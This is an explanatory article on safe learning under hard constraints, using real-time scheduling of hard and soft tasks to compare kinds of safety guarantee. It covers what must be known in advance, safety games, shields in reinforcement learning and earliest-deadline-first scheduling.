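# Learning unknown delay and demand distributions without breaking a hard constraint

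## The problem and a small example

Safe learning under hard constraints, a subject in both control theory and machine learning, concerns controllers that must act while they are still learning about the system they control, without breaking certain rules even once. A typical case is a processor that divides its time among several tasks. Jobs arrive at irregular intervals and run for varying lengths of time, and some, such as those that steer a vehicle, have strict deadlines. The processor must meet these deadlines from the first day, even if nobody yet knows how often each task will produce a job or how long the jobs will run.

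A scheduler can learn how long a job takes only by running it. This takes processor time away from other jobs and can cause a job with a strict deadline to miss that deadline.

Classical real-time scheduling avoids having to learn the distribution of running times by giving each task a budget equal to its worst-case execution time. Glaubius, Tidwell and colleagues (2012), in *Real-Time Scheduling via Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this fails for machines such as mobile robots, where the worst case may be many orders of magnitude longer than the typical one, so the schedule reserves time that almost no job uses. The same mixture of jobs with strict and lenient deadlines now appears on chips that run neural networks. *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* (2026) describes a scheduler that must certify the timing of the strict jobs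 and fits the lenient ones into the remaining slack, on hardware where a job's running time depends on which accelerator runs it.

### Basic terms

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the system is in some state and the controller picks an action. The system then moves at random to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state; for a processor, the policy is the scheduler.

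Some steps carry a cost. The mean cost of a run is the long-run average per time step,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\text{cost}_t ,$$

and the mean cost of a policy is the expected value of this average over all the runs that the policy can produce.

The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with probability above zero. A loaded die has the same support as a fair one if every face can still come up. A hard constraint must hold at every step of every possible run, including during learning, while a soft constraint may be broken for a known penalty.

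### The task model

Geeraerts, Guha and Raskin (2018), in *Safe and Optimal Scheduling for Hard and Soft Tasks*, set up the scheduling problem on a single processor whose time runs in discrete ticks. Each task releases an endless series of jobs, and three items describe task number $i$:

- a distribution $C_i$ over the number of ticks that a job needs (the demand);
- a deadline $D_i$, counted in ticks from the job's arrival;
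- a distribution $A_i$ over the number of ticks between one arrival and the next (the delay).

Tasks are either hard or soft. Every job of a hard task must finish by its deadline, while a late job of a soft task incurs a fixed penalty. The scheduler may interrupt a job and resume it later. It is non-clairvoyant, meaning it decides without knowing how the system will evolve, including how many ticks a newly arrived job will take. The aim is to find a scheduler with the lowest mean cost among those that meet every hard deadline.

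Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Learning for Near-Optimal Scheduling*, restate the model together with the assumption that holds it together:

$$\max C_i \;\le\; D_i \;\le\; \min A_i \quad\text{for every task } i .$$

The left-hand inequality ensures that even the longest job would finish in time if it had the processor to itself. The right-hand inequality ensures that when a new job of a task arrives, the deadline of the previous job has already passed. Each task therefore has at most one live job at any moment, and no backlog builds up. The model excludes systems in which late jobs queue behind one another and still have to be completed.

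Arrivals and running times are also assumed to be independent, both between tasks and from one job to the next. The hard tasks must be schedulable on their own, meaning that at least one scheduler meets all their deadlines. The full set of tasks need not be schedulable, and the interesting cases are those in which it is not.

In the MDP for a task system, each state contains three things for each task: the probability distribution of its current job's remaining running time, the number of ticks until the deadline, and the probability distribution of the time until the next arrival. At each tick, the scheduler either runs one live job or leaves the processor idle. Then, at random, a job finishes, a new one arrives, or neither happens. If a soft job is still unfinished when its successor arrives, the system discards the old job and incurs the penalty. If a hard job misses its deadline, the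 process enters a special bad state.

Geeraerts and colleagues assumed that the scheduler knows all the distributions in advance. Even then, the problem is difficult. They proved that it is PP-hard (PP is a complexity class that contains NP) and can be solved in exponential time. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues gave the scheduler only the deadlines and the lists of possible values, so it has to learn the probabilities.

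### Two tasks on one processor

The smallest instructive example, which Busatto-Gaston and colleagues take from the earlier work, has one hard task and one soft task. Each task releases a job every 3 ticks, and the job must finish within 2 ticks of its release. A hard job always needs 1 tick, while a soft job needs 1 tick with probability 0.4 and 2 ticks with probability 0.6. Missing a soft deadline carries a penalty of 10.

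Both jobs arrive at time 0 and are due at time 2. Neither job can use the third tick, because by then each has finished or failed. At time 3 two new jobs arrive and the situation is the same as at time 0, so studying one round of three ticks is enough.

Suppose the scheduler gives the first tick to the soft job. With probability 0.4, the soft job is done, the hard job takes the second tick, and there is no penalty. With probability 0.6, the soft job needs one more tick. Both jobs then need one tick each, but only one tick remains before their deadlines. A safe scheduler has to give that tick to the hard job, so the soft job misses its deadline and incurs the penalty of 10.

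Reversing the order doesn't change the mean cost. If the hard job runs first, the soft job gets the second tick and finishes with probability 0.4. In either order, the expected penalty is 0.6 × 10 = 6 per three-tick round, so the mean cost is 2 per tick.

No safe scheduler can do better. The hard job must get one of the two ticks before the deadline, which leaves at most one for the soft job, so a soft job that needs two ticks always misses. The soft task therefore misses with probability at least 0.6 in every round, even if the scheduler uses memory or randomises its choices.

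A scheduler may also run only the hard task. This is just as safe, but the soft job misses its deadline in every round, and the mean cost rises to 10/3, or about 3.33. A fourth scheduler finishes the soft job before it starts the hard one.

| Scheduler | Soft job needs 1 tick (probability 0.4) | Soft job needs 2 ticks (probability 0.6) | Mean cost of soft misses | Hard deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
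| Hard job, then soft job | both on time | soft job late | 2 | always met |
| Soft job for one tick, then hard job | both on time | soft job late | 2 | always met |
| Hard job only | soft job late | soft job late | 10/3 | always met |
| Soft job to the end, then hard job | both on time | hard job late | 0 | missed in 60% of rounds |

The last row contains the conflict between learning and safety in miniature. Running every soft job to the end is the only way to observe each one through to completion, and it is the one schedule in the table that breaks the hard deadline. It also looks best to any learner that counts only soft penalties. (In this example the damage to learning is small, because a soft job that is unfinished after one tick must be a two-tick job. With three or more possible lengths, cutting a job off can leave its true length open.)

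The probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 affect only the mean cost. If a soft job needs two ticks with probability $p$, where $0 < p < 1$, the lowest mean cost a safe scheduler can achieve is $10p/3$, and the safe actions are the same for every such $p$. A scheduler can therefore be safe from the first tick without knowing $p$. It needs to estimate $p$ only when the choice between two safe actions depends on it. That never happens in this example, but it is common when several soft tasks need the same spare ticks.

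### Three strengths of guarantee

Researchers use the word "safe" for promises of very different strength. Let $B$ be the set of bad states, for instance those in which a hard job has missed its deadline. The strictest promise is that no possible run ever enters $B$. A weaker one limits the probability that a run enters $B$ at any point:

$$\Pr(\text{the run ever enters } B)\le\delta .$$

The weakest limits an average. If $c_t$ is the damage done at step $t$ and $d$ is a budget, the requirement is

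$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le d .$$

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists all of these among seven common formulations and describes the limit on an expected total as one of the most popular. This limit is appealing largely because expected damage has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so standard methods can trade one against the other.

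The two-task system shows how much limiting the average miss rate differs from guaranteeing that no hard job misses its deadline. Suppose a scheduler normally plays safe but, in one round out of a hundred chosen at random, runs the soft job to the end. Its mean cost is 1.98, slightly lower than the best safe value. On average 0.6% of hard jobs miss their deadline, so the scheduler satisfies a rule that allows 1%. Yet the chance of at least one miss is about 45% after 100 rounds and about 99.8% after 1,000, which take three seconds on a processor with millisecond ticks.

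The same arithmetic is a reason to read probabilistic guarantees closely. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) defines its middle level of safety by a probability that applies at each time step. The careless scheduler looks good by that measure, since it meets the hard deadline with probability 99.4% in any given round. A limit on the probability of missing the deadline at any point in a whole run is much stricter, but it means little unless the length of the run is stated.

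Keeping the expected number of bad steps in a run below $\delta$ also keeps the probability of a violation below $\delta$. A run that enters a bad state has at least one bad step, so the probability of a violation cannot exceed the expected number of bad steps. But a violation probability below $\delta$ does not guarantee that the expected number is below $\delta$, and Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the two formulations are not equivalent.

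*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives a simple example: 90 of 100 episodes have a cost of 0, the other ten have a cost of 100 each, and the budget is 25. The mean cost is 10, which is within the budget, but one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget. If each unit of cost is one bad step, the probability of at least one bad step in an episode is 0.1, while the expected number is 10. To guarantee a probability of at most 0.1 by limiting the average, a designer would have to require an expected number of at most 0.1, a hundred times lower, and would reject this policy even though it already meets the probability limit.

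Tetteh and Fleming also measured the gap on simulated robot navigation tasks with the same budget of 25. On one task, the constrained policy optimization algorithm had a mean cost of 19, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139. The other policies in their comparison of five standard algorithms exceeded the budget even on average.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) uses a toy problem to show the difference between a constraint that holds on average and one that always holds. Moving left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and moving right ends the episode. If total damage must stay at or below 5 with probability one, the best policy goes left exactly five times and always does 5 units of damage. If only the expected damage must stay at or below 5, the paper's optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. It earns the same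 expected reward, but the damage follows a geometric distribution. One episode in six does no damage, and about one in three does more than 5 units.

A hard deadline in the scheduling problem is the strictest kind of guarantee because it must hold in every possible run. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) uses "hard" in the same sense and includes the learning phase. Other papers use the word for weaker constraints, sometimes in their titles. In *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026), a policy is feasible if its expected cost stays below a threshold, which limits only the average. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes "soft" from "hard" violation by whether a good episode may offset a bad one in the running total. Both totals add up expected values, and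 the paper notes that its guarantees do not imply safety in each episode.

Real-time engineers also use the weakly hard constraint, which *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning* (2026) summarises as at most $m$ misses in any window of $k$. Despite the name, this constraint must also hold on every run, but the event it forbids, more than $m$ misses in a window, is less common than a single miss.

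Even the strictest guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. Suppose a hard job is modeled as needing 1 tick but one day needs 2. If the scheduler has given the first tick to the soft job, only one tick is left before the deadline, and the hard job misses it. Krasowski and colleagues therefore require a model that covers everything relevant to safety in the real system, and they conclude that provably safe learning is not applicable without one.

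## What must be known before the first action

A scheduler that may never miss a hard deadline needs a correct worst-case limit on job length before the first job arrives. The longest job measured over many runs of the task is not a safe limit, even when the measurements look perfect.

### Why clean data cannot prove safety

Suppose a hard task has a stated limit of one tick, and 1,000 jobs in a row have stayed within it. If the true probability of an overrun is $q$, the chance of seeing 1,000 clean jobs is $(1-q)^{1000}$. With no overruns in the data, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) two-sided 95% confidence interval for $q$ starts at 0 and ends where this chance falls to 2.5%:

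$$(1-q)^{1000}=0.025,\qquad q=1-0.025^{1/1000}\approx 0.0037 .$$

The clean record therefore still allows an overrun probability of up to about 0.37%, or some 3,700 overruns in a million jobs. More data lowers this limit to roughly $3.7/n$ after $n$ clean jobs, but never to zero. In the two-task example with millisecond ticks, a million hard jobs take 50 minutes. Even if all of them are clean, the interval allows up to about 106 overruns over the next 24 hours.

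A guarantee on every run requires $q$ to be exactly zero. No finite sample can establish this, because $q$ could be positive but too small to detect, but a single overrun proves that the limit is wrong.

*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) presents a learning method based on this asymmetry. The learner faces a row of machines, some of which cause damage with an unknown probability, and it discards a machine the first time it does damage. It never discards a harmless machine and eventually finds all the harmful ones, but only after each has done damage once. A machine that does damage with probability $\mu$ per trial is detected after $1/\mu$ trials on average, so a one-in-a-thousand danger typically goes undetected for hundreds of trials. Castellano and colleagues prove limits on how often the learner uses a harmful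 machine, but they accept that a learner without prior knowledge will cause some damage in training, and a hard deadline allows no violations.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, describe a more extreme case, the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two actions is unboundedly good and the other unboundedly bad, and the agent can only guess which is which. If it can also do nothing, it can avoid the disaster, but it learns nothing about the other actions that way. Liaw and Plaut prove that if every situation is far enough from the one familiar case, no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss against the best choices shrinks to zero, so the agent needs some knowledge from outside the data.

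### The support decides which actions are safe

As the two-task example showed, the scheduler can be safe without knowing the probabilities. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues compute the safe region from only the deadlines and the lists of possible values. An action is unsafe if it could lead, however improbably, to a deadline that no scheduler can then meet. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) applies the same reasoning to machines such as vehicles and pendulums. Its model gives the set of possible next states without their probabilities, because strict safety requires even the unlikely states to be safe.

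A variant of the two-task example shows how much one entry in the list can matter. Both tasks again release a job every 3 ticks. The hard job is now due after 3 ticks, and the soft job needs 1 tick and is due after 1. If a hard job never needs more than 2 ticks, the scheduler can give the first tick to the soft job and the other two to the hard job. Every job is then on time, and the mean cost is 0.

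If a hard job can need 3 ticks, it must have the processor from the moment it arrives. The soft job then misses its deadline every round, which raises the mean cost to 10/3 when the penalty is 10. The increase is the same whether three-tick jobs are half of all hard jobs or one in a billion (about one every five weeks with millisecond ticks).

Learning the probabilities can lower the cost, but it doesn't make any more actions safe. More actions can become safe only if someone removes an outcome from the list of possible outcomes, and never having observed that outcome isn't enough to justify removing it. A surprising observation can add an outcome to the list, which leaves the set of safe actions the same or smaller.

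The safe region depends on only part of the support. The lists for soft tasks do not affect it, because the scheduler can interrupt or abandon a soft job at any time. For the running time of a hard task, only the largest value matters, since a shorter job just frees some ticks. For arrivals, the whole list can matter. Suppose a hard task releases its next job after either 3 or 6 ticks. If nothing arrives at tick 3, the scheduler has until tick 6. If only the minimum gap of 3 ticks is known, the scheduler has to be ready for a new job at every tick from tick 3 on.

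### Kinds of prior knowledge

In scheduling, the simplest knowledge to supply is two worst-case bounds for each hard task: its longest running time and the shortest gap between its arrivals. If the bounds are correct and the hard tasks are schedulable under them, the scheduler can guarantee every hard deadline on every run from the first tick, without exploring to find out which actions are unsafe.

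When a system lacks such a regular structure, the learner needs to know the whole transition graph, which lists the states that can follow each action. Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin (2018), in *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints*, assume that the graph is known but the probabilities and rewards are not. They note that under a pure safety constraint, the learner can first compute the safe actions from the graph and then learn freely among them. If the constraint also requires something to happen repeatedly, such as a robot returning to its charger, learning and obeying the constraint have to be interleaved, because the learner could otherwise put off the return forever without taking a forbidden step.

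#### A known minimum probability

If nobody knows the graph, a lower limit on the probabilities can help to recover it. Suppose every outcome that can occur at all has a probability of at least $p_{\min}$. The chance of missing a particular outcome in $n$ independent draws is then at most $(1-p_{\min})^n$, and to push this below $\delta$ the learner needs

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p_{\min})}$$

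draws. With a minimum of 0.01, the chance of missing one outcome in 1,000 draws is about 0.00004. There can be at most 100 such outcomes, so the chance of missing any of them is below 0.5%. The same 1,000 clean jobs that left room for thousands of overruns per million now give strong evidence that overruns don't happen.

*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) uses this count to decide when it has probably seen every successor of an action. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (2015) covers systems without a controller. It derives confidence bounds on properties of unlimited runs from the minimum probability alone, without knowing the graph or the number of states.

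Assuming a minimum probability for every possible outcome has two weaknesses. The resulting guarantee holds only with a stated probability, as does one from a shield built on estimated probability ranges (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*). The assumption is also stronger than it looks, because a minimum of 0.01 rules out any overrun that happens once in a thousand jobs, and a rare processor delay can easily be that uncommon. A minimum of one in a million is more believable, but the learner then needs about 6.9 million draws, rather than 688, to reduce the chance of missing a given outcome to 0.1%. It also has to collect those draws without causing the accident it is trying to rule out.

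#### A known safe policy

Often a designer can't describe the system but has a cautious controller that works. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) compares learning with and without such a controller when the constraint limits expected cost. If the learner starts with a policy known to stay strictly below the limit, with high probability every policy it runs during learning obeys the constraint. If it has to find such a policy itself, it violates the constraint for a while, but the total violation stays below a constant however long learning continues.

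Liaw and Plaut explain why slack is useful in this setting. Suppose the limit is an expected damage of 5 per episode, the known policy causes 3 on average, and no episode can cause more than 23. A learner that tries something completely unknown in one randomly chosen episode out of ten has an expected damage of at most 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 23 = 5, the limit.

A hard deadline leaves no such slack, because it permits zero misses and no policy can have fewer. The argument for letting the learner experiment under an average budget therefore fails.

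*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses a cautious policy as a fallback. This policy can come from a simulator or from old data. Before each action, the algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost that would follow if the fallback took over after that action. If the total reaches the budget, the fallback takes over immediately. The method also works on real hardware. Its guarantee covers the expected discounted cost of each episode and holds with a chosen probability, so it is weaker than a guarantee that every run stays within budget.

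In the two-task system, the scheduler can always fall back on running only the hard job. It can depart from this policy for a tick only if it can still return in time, which depends on the longest possible hard job. To know when it can safely explore, the learner therefore needs the support of the hard job's length distribution as well as a safe policy.

#### Similarity between states

A learner can also find out about a dangerous action by practising a harmless one that works the same way. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) illustrates this with a tightrope walker who trains on a rope a few feet above the ground. Its algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration, receives an initial set of safe actions, a minimum transition probability, and a table that bounds how much the outcomes of any two actions can differ. The algorithm tries a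 new action only after experience with similar actions has established that there is a safe way back.

To be sure of expanding the safe set as far as necessary, the algorithm needs practice actions whose transition probabilities are close to those of the real actions. The differences, summed over all outcomes, can be at most a quarter of the smallest nonzero transition probability. If the total were larger than that smallest probability, an outcome could be possible under the real action but never occur under the practice action.

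Under these assumptions, the algorithm avoids every dangerous action over an arbitrarily long run, with a probability the designer chooses. In a simulated grid of islands surrounded by dangerous cells, it reached no dangerous states. Three standard learning algorithms, which also had the table of similarities, reached an average of 85, 915 and 5,016 dangerous states.

Yang and colleagues studied how far this kind of learning can go in systems without randomness. Their method alternates between computing the largest feasible zone, meaning the largest set of states and actions that is certainly safe under the current model, and using data from inside the zone to make the model more precise. They prove that the zone can grow only if the model becomes more precise outside it. Since all the data come from inside, the method needs an assumption about how the system's behavior inside the zone relates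 to its behavior outside. They use a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how quickly the system's response can change as the state and action change.

The results depend heavily on the value used for this constant. In a simulation of a mass pushed along a line, the true value was 1.73. The method found the entire largest possible safe zone when given either 1.73 or 1.90. When given 2.00, an overestimate of 16%, it found 1.08% of the zone and stopped. An underestimate is worse, because the method may then exclude the true behaviour from its model and classify an unsafe action as safe.

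The scheduling model also assumes similarity, treating all jobs of a task as draws from the same distribution, so a job that runs in a quiet period counts as evidence about jobs in a busy one. This lets Busatto-Gaston and colleagues learn two distributions per task instead of estimating every transition in a system that may have more than $10^{20}$ states. The assumption can fail on real chips, where jobs that share memory slow one another down.

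### What happens when a bound is wrong

A wrong bound shows up in operation only when a hard job is still running after using up its stated maximum, or when one arrives sooner after its predecessor than the model allows. The scheduler can detect both as they happen, but not always in time to prevent a missed deadline.

If the hard job in the original two-task example needs 2 ticks instead of 1, running the soft job first makes it late, and the scheduler detects the overrun only at the deadline. If the scheduler runs the hard job first, it detects the overrun after one tick and can still finish the job on time by taking the second tick from the soft job. Both orders have a mean cost of 2, so running the hard job first gives some protection against a wrong bound without raising the mean cost. A designer has to check for this difference separately, because neither the mean cost nor the safe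 region shows it.

If a job arrives earlier than the stated minimum gap allows, a missed deadline can be unavoidable. For example, suppose a hard task's jobs need 2 ticks of work, are due 2 ticks after they arrive, and are stated to arrive at least 3 ticks apart. If a second job arrives 1 tick after the first, the scheduler must fit 4 ticks of work into 3 ticks, which is impossible. The model also has no state for this situation because it allows only one live job per task, so a precomputed table of safe actions has no entry for it.

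The guarantee is void from that moment, even if no deadline has yet passed, because the scheduler worked out its safe actions by checking only the events on the lists, and this event was not among them. Some errors in the lists are harmless, however. If a hard job is listed as taking 1 or 3 ticks and it takes 2, the safe actions are still safe because the scheduler had already allowed for 3. Yang and colleagues state the same condition for their method, in which an inaccurate model still protects the system as long as its worst prediction is at least as bad as what happens.

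When a scheduler detects a harmful violation, it can first drop all soft jobs and give every tick to the hard ones. It can then add the new value to the list, recompute the safe region and check whether the current state lies inside it. In the variation with the three-tick deadline, the first unexpected three-tick job misses its deadline because the soft job took the first tick. After the correction, the hard task always goes first, so jobs of that length miss no more deadlines, but the mean cost rises from 0 to 10/3. If the new region is empty, no scheduler can still protect all the hard tasks, and the operator has to remove one of them or relax a deadline.

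*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) automates a similar response for shields, the components that block a learner's unsafe actions. The method writes the assumptions about the environment as logical rules, checks them while the system runs, and repairs the specification with a program that learns logical rules when an observation contradicts one. It comes with a proof that safety and progress persist across repairs. But it may also modify the required guarantees when necessary, so the guarantees can be weaker after a repair than before. A repair also comes too late to prevent a missed deadline if that miss is the first sign that an assumption was wrong.

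### Are worst-case bounds just guesses?

This arguably only moves the problem, because somebody still has to supply the longest running time. If that number comes from measurements, the zero-count argument applies to it as well. A bound based on 1,000 jobs with no overruns still allows up to 3,700 overruns in a million, and a proof that assumes the bound doesn't lower that rate.

The objection is correct for bounds that come from measurements alone. The proof guarantees safety only if the bounds hold, so the guarantee is only as certain as the bounds. Engineers can also derive a limit on running time from a program's code and a model of the processor, although the model can be wrong too. They can enforce some bounds. For example, a gate that holds back early jobs until the minimum gap has passed ensures that the arrival bound holds, provided that the application can accept the delay. Enforcing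 a limit on running time doesn't help a job with a hard deadline, because a job that the system cuts off has not met its deadline.

Even a guessed bound has practical advantages over a guessed distribution. It reduces the uncertainty to a few numbers that an engineer can examine one at a time, and a single observation can expose an error. It is also clear which direction of error is safe. For example, a bound on running time that is too high reduces performance but breaks no deadline, provided that the hard tasks remain schedulable. The other kinds of prior knowledge are also guesses, and some are harder to check. Yang and colleagues suggest estimating the Lipschitz constant from recorded data by fitting a distribution to the steepest changes observed, so the guarantee again depends on a statistical estimate.

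How much margin to add depends on how it affects the schedule. In the variation above, raising the bound on the hard job from 2 ticks to 3 makes every soft job late. On the mobile robots that Glaubius and colleagues describe, the worst case can be orders of magnitude longer than a typical job, so a generous bound may leave no schedule that meets every hard deadline.

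## Computing which actions are always safe

If the deadlines and the lists of possible running times and arrival gaps are correct, a program can work out every safe action before the first job arrives. It treats scheduling as a game against an opponent who decides when jobs arrive and how long they run. A scheduler that meets every hard deadline no matter what the opponent chooses will meet them in every possible run.

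### The safety game

The game has two kinds of states. In a controller state, the scheduler picks an action. In a chance state, the opponent picks any outcome in the support, however unlikely.

The standard solution starts from the set of all states that are not themselves violations and shrinks it by repeating two deletions:

- delete a chance state if any of its possible outcomes lies outside the set;
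- delete a controller state if none of its actions leads to a chance state in the set.

Written as a formula, let $W_0$ contain every state outside the bad set $B$. Each pass then computes

$$W_{k+1}=\left\{v\in W_k:\ \begin{array}{l}v\text{ is a controller state with some successor in }W_k,\text{ or}\\ v\text{ is a chance state with all its successors in }W_k\end{array}\right\}.$$

The procedure stops when a pass deletes nothing. A finite system has only finitely many states to delete, so it always stops, and a program that keeps count of each controller state's remaining actions has to look at each transition only once. The states that remain, together with the actions that lead to remaining chance states, form the safe region. (A program can also drop any states that the system cannot reach from its starting point.)

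Treating chance as an opponent is exact for a hard constraint, though it may look too pessimistic. Every violation happens after finitely many steps, so if the opponent can cause one, some finite sequence of outcomes leads to it. The probability of that sequence is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is also positive, however small. For example, three outcomes with probability one in a thousand each occur in a row with probability one in a billion. In a finite model, a scheduler that the opponent can beat therefore also violates the constraint with positive probability under ordinary chance.

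### The two-task example worked through

In the two-task example, both jobs arrive at time 0 and are due at time 2, and the hard job needs 1 tick. The first pass deletes the chance states reached when the scheduler leaves an unfinished hard job waiting at time 1, because the job then misses its deadline. The second pass deletes nothing, because every controller state at time 1 still has an action. If the hard job is unfinished, the scheduler can run it.

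Running the hard job, running the soft job and leaving the processor idle are therefore all safe at time 0. At time 1 the scheduler must run the hard job if it has not yet done so. This rules out the schedule that runs every soft job to the end. It permits the two best schedules and the wasteful one that never runs the soft job, because the game does not include soft penalties.

The deletions reach further back if the hard job may need either 1 or 2 ticks. If the scheduler has not started the hard job by time 1, the opponent can make it miss its deadline by making it need 2 ticks, whatever the scheduler does next. The first pass deletes the chance states after all the actions available at that point, and the second deletes the controller state itself. The third deletes the chance states after running the soft job or idling at time 0, since both lead to the deleted controller state. The only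 action left at time 0 is to run the hard job.

| State | Safe actions if the hard job always needs 1 tick | Safe actions if it needs 1 or 2 ticks |
|---|---|---|
| Time 0, both jobs new | run hard, run soft, idle | run hard |
| Time 1, hard job finished | run soft, idle | run soft, idle |
| Time 1, hard job started but unfinished | (cannot occur) | run hard |
| Time 1, hard job not started | run hard | none |

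The bad event happens at time 2, but the procedure removes the decision at time 0 that would make it unavoidable. A check that looked only one tick ahead would allow the soft job to go first and detect the problem at time 1, when it is too late to prevent it.

### Why every safe action survives

The procedure deletes only hopeless states, meaning those from which no safe policy exists. A state that violates the constraint is hopeless by definition. A chance state is hopeless if any of its possible outcomes is hopeless, because that outcome may occur, and a controller state is hopeless if all its actions lead to hopeless states. The procedure deletes states by exactly these last two rules.

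Conversely, every controller state that remains has at least one action that can lead only to remaining states. A scheduler that always chooses such actions stays in the region and so never misses a hard deadline.

Together these two arguments show that the list of permitted actions in each state is complete. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues call the rule that permits all of them the most general safe scheduler. It often permits several actions and leaves the choice open, so it is not a scheduler in the usual sense. Any method of choosing from these lists is safe, including a learning algorithm or a coin toss, and every safe scheduler chooses only from them. The existence of such a rule is a result from supervisory control that Ramadge and Wonham published in 1987.

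A controller can switch freely between safe policies only when the constraint has the form "never enter a bad state". Suppose instead that a controller may do at most 5 units of damage in a run. One safe policy does all 5 units early and another does all 5 late. A controller that follows the early policy and switches to the late one halfway does 10 units. A table of safe actions works for such a constraint only if the state includes the damage done so far.

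### How fast the game grows

The work is roughly proportional to the number of states and transitions, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues estimate it with the product

$$\prod_i (c_i+1)(a_i+1),$$

where $c_i$ is the longest running time of task $i$ and $a_i$ its longest arrival gap. For the two-task example this gives 8 × 12 = 96. Each further task like the soft one multiplies the number by 12, so ten more of them would bring it to about 6 trillion. The largest system in the paper's experiments, with 4 hard and 12 soft tasks, has about $10^{30}$ states.

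The safety game can leave out the soft tasks because they do not affect the safe region. If all 16 tasks in the largest system contributed equally to the number of states, each would multiply it by about 75. The 4 hard tasks alone would then have about 30 million states, which an ordinary computer can handle, but 8 such tasks would have about $10^{15}$. Whether the exact method is practical therefore depends on the number of hard tasks.

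### Shields in machine learning

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the safety game into machine learning. Bloem and others had introduced shields two years earlier as components that correct the outputs of ordinary control software. The 2017 paper put a shield between a learning algorithm and its environment, so that the algorithm could experiment without breaking a rule.

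Its running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters. Water flows out at 0 to 1 liter per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 liters per second while a valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in an unknown way, and the learner has to find a way of running the tank that uses little energy.

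The safety game shows that the valve must not open when the level is above 93 liters. Once open, it lets in up to 2 liters per second for three seconds, which would raise the level from 93 to 99 if no water flowed out. The valve must not close below 4 liters, since up to 3 liters could drain before it may open again. At levels between these limits, the learner can choose freely. The game has only 602 states because it tracks just the water level and the recent valve settings. It leaves out the heater for the same reason a scheduler's safety game leaves out the soft tasks.

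A shield can be placed before or after the learner. If it comes before, it gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. If it comes after, it passes on safe actions and replaces unsafe ones, which also works for a finished controller that can't take such a list as input. When the shield replaces an action, the designer can either penalize the learner for the unsafe proposal or give it the reward that the replacement earned. With the second option, the learner may keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely. Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield on after training in both cases, because even the penalty doesn't guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions.

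They also prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. Whenever it blocks an action, some system consistent with the model and with everything observed so far would make that action lead to a violation with positive probability, whatever the learner did afterwards. The action may be safe in the real system, but the model and the observations so far don't establish that. If the tank ever fills faster than the 2 liters per second in the model, the construction counts the game as won and provides no guarantees from then on.

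### Earliest deadline first

When the exact game is too large to solve, a designer can use a rule that permits only some of the safe actions. A very simple rule for a single processor is to run the waiting hard job with the earliest deadline, and to run soft jobs only when no hard job is waiting.

The rule is safe because earliest deadline first meets every deadline whenever any schedule can. Suppose a schedule meets all deadlines but at some tick runs job B while job A, which is due earlier, is waiting. Job A must get a later tick before its own deadline. Swapping the two ticks makes job A run earlier and moves job B's tick before A's deadline, which is also before B's, so every job is still on time. Repeating the swap turns any successful schedule into one that always runs the job with the earliest deadline.

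Earliest deadline first must be applied only to the hard jobs. If it also orders the soft jobs, it can give a tick that a hard job needs to a soft job that is due soon. In the two-task example, both jobs are due at the same time, and breaking ties in favor of the soft job produces the unsafe schedule that runs every soft job to the end.

The rule needs no advance computation or table, which is why Busatto-Gaston and colleagues recommend it for systems with many hard tasks. But it forbids soft jobs from going first even when there is plenty of time. In the earlier variant where the soft job is due after 1 tick and the hard job has a tick to spare, the most general safe scheduler lets the soft job go first, so every job can be on time. Earliest deadline first on the hard tasks starts with the hard job, so the soft job is late in every round. This case is extreme, and on the paper's benchmarks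 the rule did only slightly worse on average.

In return, the rule tolerates wrong bounds better. It uses the deadlines but not the running times, which are needed only for the earlier check that the hard tasks can be scheduled. If a hard job runs longer than its stated maximum, earliest deadline first still meets all the hard deadlines as long as some schedule could have.

### Checking each plan against a worst-case schedule

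The exchange argument requires a single processor and jobs that the scheduler can interrupt at any time. *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* (October 2026) studies neural-network workloads that meet neither condition. Each job consists of many pieces, roughly the layers of a network, and some pieces have to wait for others. Each piece runs on one of six accelerators, and the scheduler cannot pause a hard piece once it has started.

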